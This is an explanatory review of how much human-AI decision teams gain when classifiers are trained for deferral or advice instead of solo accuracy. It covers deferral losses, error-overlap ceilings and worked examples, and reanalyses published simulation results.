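# How much human-AI teams gain when models are trained for the team: evidence from simulations and user studies

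## What counts as a gain from training a model for the team?

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new cases into categories, such as chest X-rays with or without pneumonia, or forum posts that do or don't break the rules. In many of these jobs a person works alongside the classifier, and developers can train the model in two ways. Standard training makes the model as accurate as possible on its own, and developers add any rule for involving the person afterwards. Team-optimized training minimizes a loss (a numerical penalty for bad results) that scores the final result of person and model together. A model trained for the team may do worse on cases the person handles well, provided it does better on the others.

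Team-optimized training requires records of people's answers as well as the correct answers, and it involves training or retraining the model itself. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) keeps the model fixed and learns only the rule for handing cases over, on the grounds that retraining modern pretrained models can be "prohibitively expensive". Whether retraining is worth the expense depends on how much it improves on a sensible division of labour with an ordinary model. A published figure for a human-AI team may well measure something other than that improvement.

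### Three forms of team

In deferral, the system hands a case to a human, who decides it instead of the model. The rejector is the part of the system that chooses which cases to hand over. Methods that learn this choice from data are called "learning to defer", a name that goes back to *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017). Earlier work on "rejection learning" let a model decline a case at a fixed penalty, regardless of what happened to the case afterwards. *Predict Responsibly* replaced that penalty with the actual decision-maker's loss on the case. Its example is a melanoma detector that is unreliable on non-pigmented tumours. With a fixed penalty, the detector would tend to pass those cases on, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the team does better when the model answers despite its uncertainty. Rejection learning is the special case in which the decision-maker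 has the same loss on every example.

In a second arrangement, used in *Learning to Complement Humans* (Wilder, Horvitz and Kamar, 2020), the system incurs a penalty each time it consults a person, and the aim is to maximize the quality of the final answers minus the total penalty. The system can in principle combine the human's answer with its own prediction. For one of their two families of methods, though, Wilder and colleagues got better results by always adopting the human's answer, so consulting a person amounted to deferring to them at a penalty. They described their methods as the first to train a model jointly with a policy for allocating cases. That claim is slightly overstated, since Madras and colleagues had already minimized a single loss over both the model and the policy.

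A model can also give advice and leave the decision to a person. *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) studies a model that attaches a confidence value to each recommendation. The person either accepts the recommendation or solves the case unaided, which takes effort. Training can influence that choice only through the recommendations and their confidence values. If people solve every low-confidence case themselves, the model's accuracy on those cases doesn't help the team. Bansal and colleagues add that deferral systems don't make this kind of training redundant, because users form their own view of a model's reliability even on the cases it doesn't hand over to them.

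The survey *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) classifies this kind of advice as "human overseeing" and deferral as "learning to abstain". It also describes a more ambitious category, "learning together", in which the person and the machine correct each other over repeated rounds. None of the three set-ups above involves this repeated mutual correction.

### The deferral loss

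Write x for the features of a case, y for its correct answer, m(x) for the model's answer and h for the human's. The rejector r(x) equals 0 when the model answers and 1 when the case goes to the human. The loss that Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, set out to minimize is then

L(m, r) = P( m(x) ≠ y and r(x) = 0 ) + P( h ≠ y and r(x) = 1 )

The formula adds the share of all cases that the model keeps and gets wrong to the share that it hands over and the human gets wrong. The model's mistakes on deferred cases don't count, so it can specialize. The human may also know things the model doesn't, such as a patient's history when the model sees only the X-ray.

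System accuracy is 1 − L, the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the model or a human. Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides itself, P( r(x) = 0 ). Two systems can have the same system accuracy but very different coverage, and the one with lower coverage takes more human time.

The deferral loss counts mistakes, so a tiny change to the model usually leaves it unchanged, and the usual training methods, which follow the slope of the loss, can't minimize it directly. Researchers therefore minimize a surrogate loss, a smooth function that stands in for the true one. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) introduced a surrogate for which minimizing over all possible functions also minimizes the deferral loss. Real models cannot represent all possible functions, so the guarantee may not hold for them. Mozannar and colleagues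 later built artificial data on which a linear model and a linear rejector can together make no errors, and several established methods, including that surrogate, failed to find the pair. A disappointing result for team-optimized training may therefore be due to the surrogate.

*Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues, 2022) formalizes the comparison between the two ways of training. In "staged" learning, developers first fit the most accurate model and then the best rejector for it, while in "joint" learning they choose both together. If developers carry out both procedures as well as possible, the difference between the two deferral losses measures only the benefit of training for the team.

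Such a difference can arise only when the model cannot be good at everything. Mozannar and Sontag give the simplest example, in which the population has two groups, the model can only separate classes with a straight boundary, and the expert is perfect on the larger group. A model trained alone fits its one boundary to both groups and probably fails to separate the classes in either. If it is trained for the team, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well.

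### A worked example

Suppose that 60% of cases are of type A, where the human is right 95% of the time, and 40% are of type B, where the human is right 60% of the time. A standard model scores 95% on A and 65% on B. After retraining for the team, it scores 70% on A and 85% on B. The rejector distinguishes only between the two types and sends each to whichever of the human or the model is better at it.

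| | Type A (60% of cases) | Type B (40% of cases) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 95% | 60% | 81% |
| Standard model alone | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Retrained model alone | 70% | 85% | 76% |
| Human with standard model | 95% | 65% | 83% |
| Human with retrained model | 95% | 85% | 91% |

The team's deferral loss is 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.35 = 0.17 with the standard model and 0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.09 with the retrained model.

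The routing gain is how much a team outperforms its better member when it uses a standard model and a good rule for dividing cases between the human and the model. Here it is zero because the human ties with the standard model on A and does worse on B, so the team scores 83%, the same as the model alone. The training gain is the further improvement from retraining the model for the team, with the rule tuned equally well for both models, and here it is 8 percentage points. The retrained model is 7 points less accurate than the standard model on its own, so choosing between them by solo accuracy would select the worse model for the team.

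A finer rejector could improve both teams by identifying, within each type, the individual cases that only one member gets wrong. It could prevent any mistake except those in the error overlap, the share of cases that both the human and the model get wrong.

The gain splits differently if the standard model is slightly different. Suppose it scores 80% on type A and 75% on type B, or 78% overall. The human now takes type A, the model takes type B, and the team reaches 87%, a routing gain of 6 points over the human's 81%. Retraining the model to 70% on A and 85% on B, as before, brings the team to 91%, a training gain of 4 points. A paper that compared only the final team with the human would report a gain of 10 points, although more than half of it was available without retraining the model.

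### Better than what?

The team with the retrained model scores 91% in the table, which is 10 points above the human alone, 15 above the retrained model alone, and 8 above the team with a standard model. All three differences could be reported as gains, but only the last measures the value of retraining, and only if the team with the standard model had a fair rule for sharing the work.

The rule can easily be unfair. The most obvious example is a confidence threshold, which defers to the human whenever a standard model's confidence falls below a chosen value. If the standard model is less confident on type B, where it is also less accurate, a badly chosen threshold sends all of type B to the human, who is even less accurate there. The standard team's accuracy drops to 81%, and the retrained team appears to gain 10 points, two of which come from the bad threshold.

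The measured gain from a human-AI team can depend heavily on what the team is compared with. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating meta-analysis of human-AI experiments, uses "augmentation" for a comparison with humans working alone and "synergy" for a comparison with whichever of human and AI did better alone. Across 1,955 measured effects, human-AI combinations beat humans alone by 0.53 on a standardized scale that divides each difference by the spread of the scores. Across the 171 effects for which the experimenters had also measured the AI alone, the combinations did worse than the better member by 0.35.

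Those two averages come from different sets of experiments, so the choice of comparison may not explain the whole change from positive to negative. They are also weak evidence about deferral. In an earlier meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), only four effects, about 1% of the total, came from experiments that fixed the division of labour in advance. The negative average is a reason for caution about unstructured collaboration, but it barely weakens the evidence for a gain from training.

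The units used to report a gain cause as much confusion as the yardstick it is measured against. In the worked example, the team's errors fall from 17% of cases to 9%, which is a gain of 8 points or a 47% cut in errors. Both figures are correct, but points measure how many more cases per hundred the team gets right, while the relative figure measures the share of its earlier mistakes that disappear. The same gain in points cuts errors by a larger share when accuracy starts higher. Raising accuracy from 60% to 68% is also a gain of 8 points but cuts errors by only 20%, while raising it from 98% to 99% is a gain of 1 point and cuts errors by half.

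The size of the gain also depends on the fee charged for human time. Wilder and colleagues report percentage cuts in total loss, which is the loss from errors plus the fees for querying the human. In the example, the team with the standard model never needs to ask the human, so its total loss stays at 0.17. The team with the retrained model asks in 60% of cases. If the fee per question is 0.05, one-twentieth of the loss from a mistake, its total loss is 0.09 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.12, and the cut shrinks from 47% to 29%. At a fee of 0.10 the cut is 12%. Above roughly 0.13, the standard model working alone has the lower total loss. Wilder and colleagues varied the fee from 0 to 0.2. Over that range, the effect of retraining on this imaginary team would go from a large cut in total loss to an increase.

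Bansal and colleagues use a different unit, expected utility, which adds one point for a correct decision and subtracts penalties for mistakes and effort. A gain of 0.05 in utility may come entirely from saving people effort, so it is not equivalent to a 5-point gain in accuracy.

### Where the human answers come from

To measure any of these gains a researcher needs human answers, and there are three ways to get them.

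A synthetic expert is a simulated human whose answers come from a formula. In a common version for a ten-class image task, which Mozannar and colleagues also use, the expert is always right on the first K classes and guesses on the rest. Madras and colleagues, citing the difficulty of obtaining real decision data, trained a second classifier to act as the decision-maker and gave it a fact that the model lacked. They then flipped 30% of its answers on one subgroup to imitate an inconsistent human. Bansal and colleagues also use a formula for their user, who is equally accurate on every case and perfectly rational about when to accept advice.

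When the human is invented, the experimenter largely decides how much the team can gain from training. If the invented human in the worked example were 80% accurate on type B instead of 60%, the team with the standard model would reach 89%, because the human would then take type B too. The team with the retrained model would stay at 91%, so the gain from training would shrink from 8 points to 2 even though neither model had changed.

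Replayed answers are answers that people gave earlier, which the experimenter looks up as if asking them now. Wilder and colleagues replayed volunteers' labels of galaxy images and the diagnoses of pathologists who had examined lymph-node slides under time pressure. Replay preserves the pattern of real human mistakes, so the experimenter doesn't have to invent one. It also fixes each answer in advance, so a pathologist's recorded diagnosis is the same whether the slide arrived in an ordinary pile or because a machine had flagged it as difficult.

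Only a live study, in which people decide cases while the system is running or see its output as they work, can detect a change in their behaviour. Live studies are also the slowest and most expensive way to collect answers, and the early papers did not include them. Bansal and colleagues called experiments with human subjects an important next step and asked whether their simple model of the user would be good enough for the gains to appear in practice.

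## How much can team training gain at most?

The error overlap puts a ceiling on what a team can gain over its better member. Let e_h be the share of all cases that the human gets wrong, e_m the share that the model gets wrong, and e_both the error overlap. Even a perfect chooser, who picks the right member whenever there is one, makes mistakes on e_both of the cases. The better member working alone makes mistakes on the smaller of e_h and e_m, so the team's gain over its better member is at most

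min(e_h, e_m) − e_both

Suppose the human errs on 15% of cases and the model on 10%. If their errors are independent, the human is equally likely to err whether the model is right or wrong. Both are then wrong on 0.15 × 0.10 = 1.5% of cases, and the ceiling is 8.5 points. In general, the ceiling for independent errors is the better member's error rate times the weaker member's accuracy, here 10% × 85%. If the human also errs on every case the model gets wrong, both are wrong on 10% of cases and the team cannot improve on the model.

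This ceiling applies to one particular human and model. Retraining changes e_m and, if it works, lowers e_both, so the ceiling for the standard model doesn't limit what a retrained one can do. A retrained model that was right on every case the human gets wrong would have no overlap with the human's errors, however badly it did on other cases. The overlap alone therefore limits the training gain only loosely, to the whole error rate of the team with the standard model. A tighter limit depends on the information about a case available to the model and the rejector.

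### What the rejector can know

A perfect chooser knows who is right on each case. A real rejector sees only the input x. Write p_m(x) for the probability that the model is wrong on cases with input x, and p_h(x) for the probability that the human is. The best the rejector can do is pick whichever is smaller at each input, so the lowest error it can reach is

average over x of min( p_m(x), p_h(x) )

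The lowest team error achievable with a rejector is never below e_both, because the human and the model can't both be wrong more often than either one is, and it can be far above it. Suppose the human errs on 15% of cases and the model on 10%. If the rejector can't distinguish between inputs, it sends everything to the model and the team gains nothing, although the ceiling would be 8.5 points if their errors were independent. If it can distinguish between two equally common kinds of input, the team may do better. For example, the human might err on 2% of the first kind and the model on 14%, while the human errs on 28% of the second kind and the model on 6%. The overall error rates are still 15% and 10%, but the team can now reach 4%, a gain of 6 points. If errors are independent within each kind, a perfect chooser would gain about 9 points.

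In principle, a rejector that can make arbitrarily fine distinctions between inputs could reach the ceiling whenever the input determines the correct answer, because it could identify every input the model gets wrong. In a two-class task, though, the same system could reverse the model's answer on those inputs and would not need the human.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, show roughly how much the chooser's information matters. They collected 28,997 classifications of noisy photographs from 145 people and used a statistical rule to combine one person's answer with one model's. On the noisiest images, accuracy was 63.6% when the rule used only the two answers. It rose to 74.8% when the rule also used both members' confidence and corrected for each one's habitual mistakes on particular classes, with the same human answers and models.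 Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, used a simpler rule and found no benefit from confidence on the noisiest of these images, so the size of the effect depends on the method. Both methods need the human's answer on every case, but a deferral system has to choose before the human has looked.

A human who has information the model lacks can beat even the best possible prediction from x. For example, some X-rays might be so ambiguous that the best reading of the image is wrong 30% of the time. Suppose half of these patients have a medical history that settles the diagnosis, and the doctor is always right about them. She is right about half of the rest, so her overall error is 25%, and the rejector should send her all of these X-rays. If the rejector's input showed which patients had a useful history,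 it would send her only those, and the team's error would fall to 15%.

### When retraining can't help

The deferral loss counts p_m(x) at the inputs the model keeps and p_h(x) at those handed to the human, and training the model changes only p_m(x). The best possible predictor gives the most probable answer at every input, so no other model has a lower p_m(x) anywhere, and switching to another model can't lower the loss, whichever inputs the rejector hands over. Deferral may still help, as in the doctor example. Charusaie and colleagues likewise note that with a rich enough class of models, developers may not need to know anything about the human to train the classifier, though the best team may still hand some cases over.

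The same reasoning gives a limit for imperfect models. At each input, retraining can remove at most the error that the standard model makes in excess of the best possible predictor, and the improvement counts only on cases the model keeps. So if both teams have equally well-tuned rejectors, the training gain is at most

e_m − e_best

where e_best is the error rate of the best possible predictor from the same inputs. If the standard model errs on 10% of cases and the best possible predictor on 8%, team training can gain no more than 2 points, even if the overlap ceiling is 8.5.

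In the worked example with case types A and B, retraining gained 8 points by giving up accuracy on A to improve on B. A model that kept the standard model's 95% on A and also reached 85% on B would be 91% accurate on its own, 8 points better than the standard model. Team training got the team to 91% with a model that couldn't do both, but a sufficiently better model would have reached 91% without team training.

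Team training can therefore produce a gain only if the standard model falls short of the best possible one. The model may have too little capacity, as when a single straight boundary has to fit two different groups. It may have seen too few examples, in which case focusing training on the cases the model will decide can help. Or the training loss may poorly reflect the number of mistakes, so that standard training settles on a worse model than it could have found. In this last case, changing the loss may help for reasons that have little to do with the human.

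The argument also assumes that whoever assigns the cases sees nothing that the model doesn't. That assumption can fail when a person decides whether to follow the model's advice. Suppose 100 patients have identical-looking X-rays and 60 of them have pneumonia. The best possible predictor answers "pneumonia" for all of them. The doctor recognizes 50 of the sick patients from their files and decides those cases herself, so only 10 of the remaining 50 are sick. The predictor is wrong on 40 of those 50, while a model trained on the cases where she takes advice would answer "no pneumonia" and be wrong on 10.

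### The theorem on joint training

Charusaie and colleagues proved a result about the gap between staged training, which fits the most accurate model first and then a rejector for it, and joint training of the two. The result covers two-class tasks in which only mistakes count. It assumes that both procedures find their optimum on the true distribution of cases, so limited capacity is the only constraint.

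They measure the capacity of a class of models by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that models in the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is three. Let d_H be the VC dimension of the classifiers and d_R that of the rejectors. For any pair of classes, some combination of data and human makes the gap between staged and joint training as large as it can be. Let Δ be the smallest value that this worst-case gap takes over all pairs of classes with the given dimensions. Then

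1 / (d_H + 1) ≤ Δ ≤ d_R / d_H

When d_R = 10, the worst-case gap is between 4.8 and 50 percentage points for d_H = 20 and between 0.1 and 1 percentage point for d_H = 1,000.

For any classes of this size, the lower bound guarantees that there are data and a human for which staged training loses at least that much, though on ordinary data it may lose nothing. The upper bound is a guarantee only for well-chosen classes, since Δ refers to the best pair. It is uninformative when the rejectors are as rich as the classifiers, because no gap can exceed 100 points anyway. The theorem supports the idea that richer models leave less for team training to gain, but it can't be used to predict the gain on a particular dataset.

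Limited data can favour staged training over joint training. Joint training can use only cases with a recorded human answer, whereas the first stage of staged training can use any case with a correct label, and those are usually far more plentiful. Charusaie and colleagues show that if the class of models contains the best possible predictor, staged training can have the better guarantee on its error when human answers are scarce. They compare upper bounds on the error, so the result doesn't prove that joint training does worse in such cases.

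### More overlap, more to gain from retraining

Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, used a simulation to test the role of overlap. They generated 100,000 imaginary college applicants, about three-quarters of them from a privileged group. Test scores predicted admission better than grades did in that group, and grades predicted it better in the other. The model, a random forest, pooled the votes of many shallow decision trees. The simulated human followed the model's advice whenever their confidence in their own judgement fell below a threshold drawn from between 0.8 and 0.9. For the team-optimized version, Mahmood and colleagues weighted each training case by one minus the human's confidence, so that the model concentrated on cases where the human was likely to follow its advice.

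The standard model did better on the privileged majority than on the other group. Mahmood and colleagues varied the human's accuracy on the two groups, from having the same strengths as the model to having the opposite ones, while trying to hold overall accuracy steady. Across that range, the correlation between the human's decisions and the standard model's fell from 0.52 to 0.31. Retraining helped whether their strengths were similar or different, but considerably more when they were similar. Their explanation is that a standard model with different strengths from the human already complements them, so retraining produces much the same model.

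We would expect this given the ceiling. When the standard model shares the human's mistakes, e_both is close to the better member's error rate, and no rule for dividing cases between them can gain much. Retraining can gain more because it moves the model's mistakes to cases the human handles well, which lowers e_both. When the human and the standard model share few mistakes to begin with, their team can already get most of the available gain.

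However, the correlations of 0.52 and 0.31 are between decisions, and two accurate deciders often agree because both are right. Calculating the share of joint errors from these correlations would also require knowing how accurate each side was. The simulated human's confidence also depends on the applicant's group, which the model doesn't appear to receive as an input. Some of the gain may therefore arise as it did with the doctor's files, rather than because the trees were too small.

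### How much do people and models actually overlap?

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced a measure of overlap that allows for accuracy. It is needed because two deciders who are usually right will agree on most cases by chance, and raw overlap, as *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) puts it, "mostly restates accuracy". Error consistency, written κ, starts from the share of cases on which the two are both right or both wrong. It subtracts the share expected from independent errors and divides by the largest excess that would be possible if their accuracies were equal. Independent errors give 0 and identical errors give 1. Rearranging the definition gives the error overlap:

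e_both = e_h × e_m + κ × (e_h + e_m − 2 × e_h × e_m) / 2

When the human errs on 15% of cases and the model on 10%, a κ of 0.3 means that both err on 4.8% of cases, so the team can gain at most 5.2 points over the model alone.

One of the experiments analysed by Geirhos and colleagues used pictures in which an object's shape conflicted with a texture taken from another object. ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, had an average κ of only 0.068 with the human observers, compared with 0.331 between one human and another. Despite this low κ, the ceiling on a team's gain is under 2 points, because ResNet-50 identified the shape in just 18% of pictures, while the ten people averaged 77.5%. Putting these averages into the formula gives an overlap of about 20.7% of all cases, out of the 22.5% that people got wrong.

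With accuracies that far apart, κ can't rise above about 0.12, so 0.068 is more than halfway from independence to complete overlap. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) also concludes that the low consistency reported between people and models comes at least partly from their difference in accuracy. So a low κ on its own is poor evidence that a team has much to gain.

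More recent models have overtaken people. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 people and a large set of vision models on photographs with unusual artificial distortions. The average person was right 47.0% of the time and the best model, EVA-G, 67.5%. Across the models, κ with human answers ranged from about 0 to 0.45. The table gives the ceilings implied by average accuracies, first for independent errors and then for errors that overlap more. For ResNet-50, the second figure uses the measured κ of 0.068. For EVA-G, both overall and on single distortions, it uses 0.45, the top of the reported range.

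| Pictures and model | Human errors | Model errors | Ceiling, independent errors | Ceiling, higher overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting textures, ResNet-50 (Geirhos and colleagues) | 22.5% | 82% | 4 points | 2 points |
| All distortions, EVA-G (Li and colleagues) | 53.0% | 32.5% | 15 points | 4 points |
| "Glitched" images, EVA-G (Li and colleagues) | 29.0% | 29.2% | 21 points | 11 points |
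| Brightness checkerboard, EVA-G (Li and colleagues) | 46.9% | 2.8% | 1.5 points | 0 points |

The last two rows involve the same model and the same pool of participants. On the glitched images, the model and the participants are equally accurate, so a team can gain a lot even if their errors overlap considerably. On the checkerboard images, the model is so much more accurate that a team can gain at most 1.5 points, unless the model's and participants' errors coincide less often than chance. A κ of 0.45 is impossible on these images because once κ reaches about 0.06, the participants already make every error the model makes.

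These are rough figures for pictures designed to be difficult. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds in the experiment with conflicting textures and for 2.5 seconds in *LAION-C*. A radiologist with time to think would make fewer mistakes, and perhaps different ones.

These estimates also describe an average person. In *More Accurate, Less Human*, the κ between pairs of ten human observers averaged 0.489 but ranged from 0.150 to 0.812. For two deciders who each err on 15% of cases, the ceiling is 10.8 points at the lowest κ and 2.4 at the highest. If a model's overlap with different users varies nearly as much, retraining it for the average user could leave some users with very little to gain.

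Steyvers and colleagues estimated a different quantity, the correlation between the underlying scores that two deciders give to the possible labels. It was about 0.33 to 0.4 for a human and a model, compared with 0.62 to 0.7 for two humans and 0.65 to 0.75 for two models. These correlations can't be used in the formula for e_both, but they support the idea that a person and a model fail more independently than two people or two models do. Even so, a mixed pair beat both a pair of humans and a pair of models only within a fairly narrow range where the human and the model were about equally accurate. The range would be wider if their scores were uncorrelated, but it would still be limited.

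Overlap below chance would be even better. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove that if a model's prediction errors are negatively correlated with the human's, a decision-maker can find strategies guaranteed to improve expected utility. The image studies give little reason to expect this, since they report mostly positive values of κ. Positive overlap can do extra harm when the model only advises. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) analyses a person who treats the model's agreement as independent confirmation. Overlap makes the model's information less valuable to this person, who also counts the shared evidence twice.

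A less accurate human can still improve a team. Yáñez and colleagues asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models to tell real research abstracts from versions with altered results. The models were more accurate than the neuroscientists, yet adding a human improved every team of models. The researchers had chosen models and test items that kept the models' lead small, because they expected a smaller gain if one teammate was far better than the other.

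A highly accurate model also makes it harder to train a rejector that picks the right cases to hand over to the human. The rejector should hand over a case only if the model is more likely than the human to be wrong on it. On the checkerboard images, people are wrong 46.9% of the time and the model 2.8% of the time. The rejector would have to find images on which the model is wrong about half the time, or more often if people also find those images harder.

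## What does team training gain when the human is assumed to be rational?

Bansal and colleagues (AAAI 2021) tested team training with a simulated person who either accepts the model's advice or solves the case unaided, always choosing the option with the higher expected payoff. The measured gain therefore depends on the simulation's assumptions.

### When a rational person accepts advice

A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake costs β points, with β at least 1. Accepting a recommendation is free, but solving a case costs a further λ in time and effort. The person solves every case with the same probability a of being right. They also take the model's stated confidence q at face value, as the probability that its recommendation is correct. The two options are then worth

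accept: q − (1 − q) × β

solve: a − (1 − a) × β − λ

Accepting is at least as good as solving when q is at or above the threshold

c = a − λ / (1 + β)

More expensive effort lowers the threshold, and more expensive mistakes raise it towards a.

In their main experiments, Bansal and colleagues set a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. The person never makes a mistake, so solving always earns 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Accepting earns 1 if the recommendation is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The threshold for accepting is a 0.75 probability that the recommendation is right, because accepting then earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average, the same as solving.

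Training needs a score for each case. Let q_y be the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. The expected team utility of a case is

(1 + β) × q_y − β, if the model's confidence is at least c

(1 + β) × a − β − λ, otherwise

In the main setting, a case scores 2q_y − 1 if the person accepts the model's answer, where q_y is the model's confidence in the correct answer, and 0.5 if the person solves it. An accepted case scores 0.8 if the model is 90% confident in the correct answer and −0.8 if it is 90% confident in the wrong one. Bansal and colleagues also report empirical utility, which uses the actual payoffs of 1 and −1 for those two cases and still counts a case the person solves as 0.5.

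### The results on six datasets

Four of the datasets are real and cover German loan applicants, credit risk (FICO), reoffending (recidivism) and deaths among hospital patients (MIMIC). The other two are synthetic. Moons consists of two interlocking crescents of points, and Scenario1 was built to illustrate the argument for team training. On each dataset, Bansal and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) and a small neural network, and averaged the results over 50 random splits into training and test data.

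In the table, each arrow runs from the standard model's result to the retrained model's. The last column shows what the better team member would earn alone, which is the larger of 0.5 (for a person who solves every task) and twice the standard model's accuracy minus 1 (for a person who accepts every answer from the model).

| Data and model | Expected utility | Empirical utility | Better member alone |
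|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, linear | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 | 0.500 |
| FICO, network | 0.472 → 0.500 | 0.574 → 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Recidivism, linear | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Recidivism, network | 0.467 → 0.500 | 0.521 → 0.500 | 0.500 |
| German, linear | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 | 0.508 |
| German, network | 0.530 → 0.503 | 0.618 → 0.562 | 0.504 |
| MIMIC, linear | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 | 0.762 |
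| MIMIC, network | 0.719 → 0.768 | 0.799 → 0.770 | 0.762 |
| Moons, linear | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 | 0.770 |
| Moons, network | 0.944 → 0.993 | 0.989 → 0.995 | 1.000 |
| Scenario1, linear | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 | 0.716 |
| Scenario1, network | 0.826 → 0.906 | 0.854 → 0.911 | 1.000 |

Expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 rows, by as much as 0.102. Empirical utility fell in all eight rows on real data, by 0.019 to 0.075, and rose in three of the four synthetic rows.

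On the real data, teams with standard models already earned between 0.02 and 0.11 more than their better member did alone, which is a routing gain. Retraining removed some of that gain on the German data, nearly all of it on MIMIC, and all of it on FICO and recidivism.

The three synthetic gains are also less impressive than they look, because in each case a person who accepted every recommendation from the standard model would have earned more than the retrained team did. A rational person with reliable confidence values should never do worse than by accepting everything, so the standard models must have been underconfident. The standard network on Scenario1 was right on practically every case, yet its team's payoff of 0.854 implies that the person solved about 29% of them. Retraining corrected part of this underconfidence, and adjusting the standard model's stated confidence might have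 corrected as much.

### Four gains that come from a perfect human

If the human solves every case, the team's utility is exactly 0.5. On FICO and recidivism, all four retrained models have an expected and an empirical utility of 0.500. These models therefore probably never reach the confidence threshold, leaving every case to the perfect human.

The accuracy figures fit this inference. Retraining cut the models' accuracy from about 73% to 48% on FICO and from about 67% to 50% on recidivism, roughly what guessing would achieve. In *Optimizing AI for Teamwork*, a preprint of the same paper, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020) confirm the inference for the linear models. They explain that on these two datasets the standard model's expected utility is lower than the human's, so the classifier learns "to be always uncertain".

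The team would therefore get the four reported gains in expected utility, of 0.013 to 0.033, by switching the model off. But switching it off lowers the team's actual payoff by 0.02 on recidivism and about 0.075 on FICO.

### Why the two measures disagree

The disagreement follows from the formula for expected utility. Suppose the person accepts a group of recommendations that the model states with confidence q and that are right with probability p. Their average payoff is 2p − 1. Their average expected utility is

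p × (2q − 1) + (1 − p) × (1 − 2q) = (2p − 1) × (2q − 1)

The second factor is below 1 unless the model reports 100% confidence, so the measure undervalues good advice given with accurately stated uncertainty. The table shows the effect on recommendations that are right 80% of the time.

| Stated confidence | The person | Average payoff | Average expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | accepts | 0.60 | 0.36 |
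| Below 75% | solves | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Almost 100% | accepts | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The score is lowest when the model's confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches how often the model is right. Training can raise the score by making the model less confident, but the person then takes over the case and the payoff falls by 0.1. Training can also raise the score by making the model overconfident, which doesn't change the payoff. With calibrated confidence, accepting recommendations scores better than leaving the cases to the person only when the recommendations are right more than about 85% of the time.

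On FICO and recidivism, the models became less confident. On MIMIC they probably became more confident, since expected and empirical utility almost coincide after retraining, which normally requires near-certainty on the cases the person accepts. Exaggerated confidence can still lower empirical utility. A linear model has a single slope, so raising its confidence on cases far from its decision boundary also raises it on cases close to the boundary, and the person then accepts the model's answer on some cases they should have solved themselves.

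Bansal and colleagues call the problem a "loss-metric mismatch", a known difficulty in machine learning where improving one measure doesn't improve another. They defend expected utility because utility theory defines ideal decisions as those that maximize it. They also say that it encourages calibrated confidence, meaning that recommendations made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and that it is useful when outcomes arrive late or the correct answer is only probable.

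This defence is only partly convincing. Utility theory averages payoffs over the real chances of each outcome, and empirical utility estimates that average directly from test cases with known answers. The training measure replaces the real chances with the model's own probabilities, and as the example shows, it can reward a model for misstating the chances. The measure may be a workable substitute where nobody can yet check the answers, but an increase in it is weak evidence that a team makes better decisions.

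### Could better optimization have found a gain?

The loss was also hard to minimize. Expected utility is constant below the threshold, so its gradient there is zero and gradient-based training has nothing to act on. Randomly initialized models were uncertain about most cases, so their training made no progress. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from the fully trained standard model, and training may have got stuck near that starting point.

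To test this, they cut each real dataset down to its two most informative features and searched exhaustively through linear classifiers, which avoids getting stuck in a local optimum. Expected utility now rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility still fell on all but Scenario1. On FICO and recidivism, expected utility was again 0.500. Poor optimization therefore doesn't explain the mismatch.

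Bansal and colleagues then searched for the classifier with the highest empirical utility. This gives the paper's cleanest estimate of the training gain, because it compares actual payoffs and avoids the difficulties of gradient-based training. On test data, utility rose by 0.068 on Scenario1 and 0.034 on Moons, but only by 0.007 on recidivism and 0.005 on MIMIC. It fell by 0.004 on FICO and 0.016 on German, which they attribute to overfitting (choosing a classifier that suits the training cases too closely). A gain of 0.007 is about as valuable as having the person handle 14 fewer cases in every 1,000. The search covered only linear models with two features, so it doesn't rule out larger gains for other models.

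The preprint also reports results for an earlier loss, the negative logarithm of expected utility. In its main comparison, the gains on real data were at most 0.018, and most were 0.003 or less. The preprint's utilities for standard models are close to the empirical utilities published later, so these seem to be small gains in actual payoff. Where this loss brought no improvement, the retrained model made the same predictions as the standard one, and Bansal and colleagues could not tell whether no improvement was possible or the optimizer had failed to find one. For two-feature linear models, the later exhaustive search suggests that very little improvement was possible.

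### What the assumptions do to the result

If people are assumed to be equally accurate on every case, a model can't specialize in the cases they find difficult, which is the main reason to train it for a team. Solving a case has a fixed value, so the problem is mathematically the same as rejection learning. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about teams whose members have different strengths.

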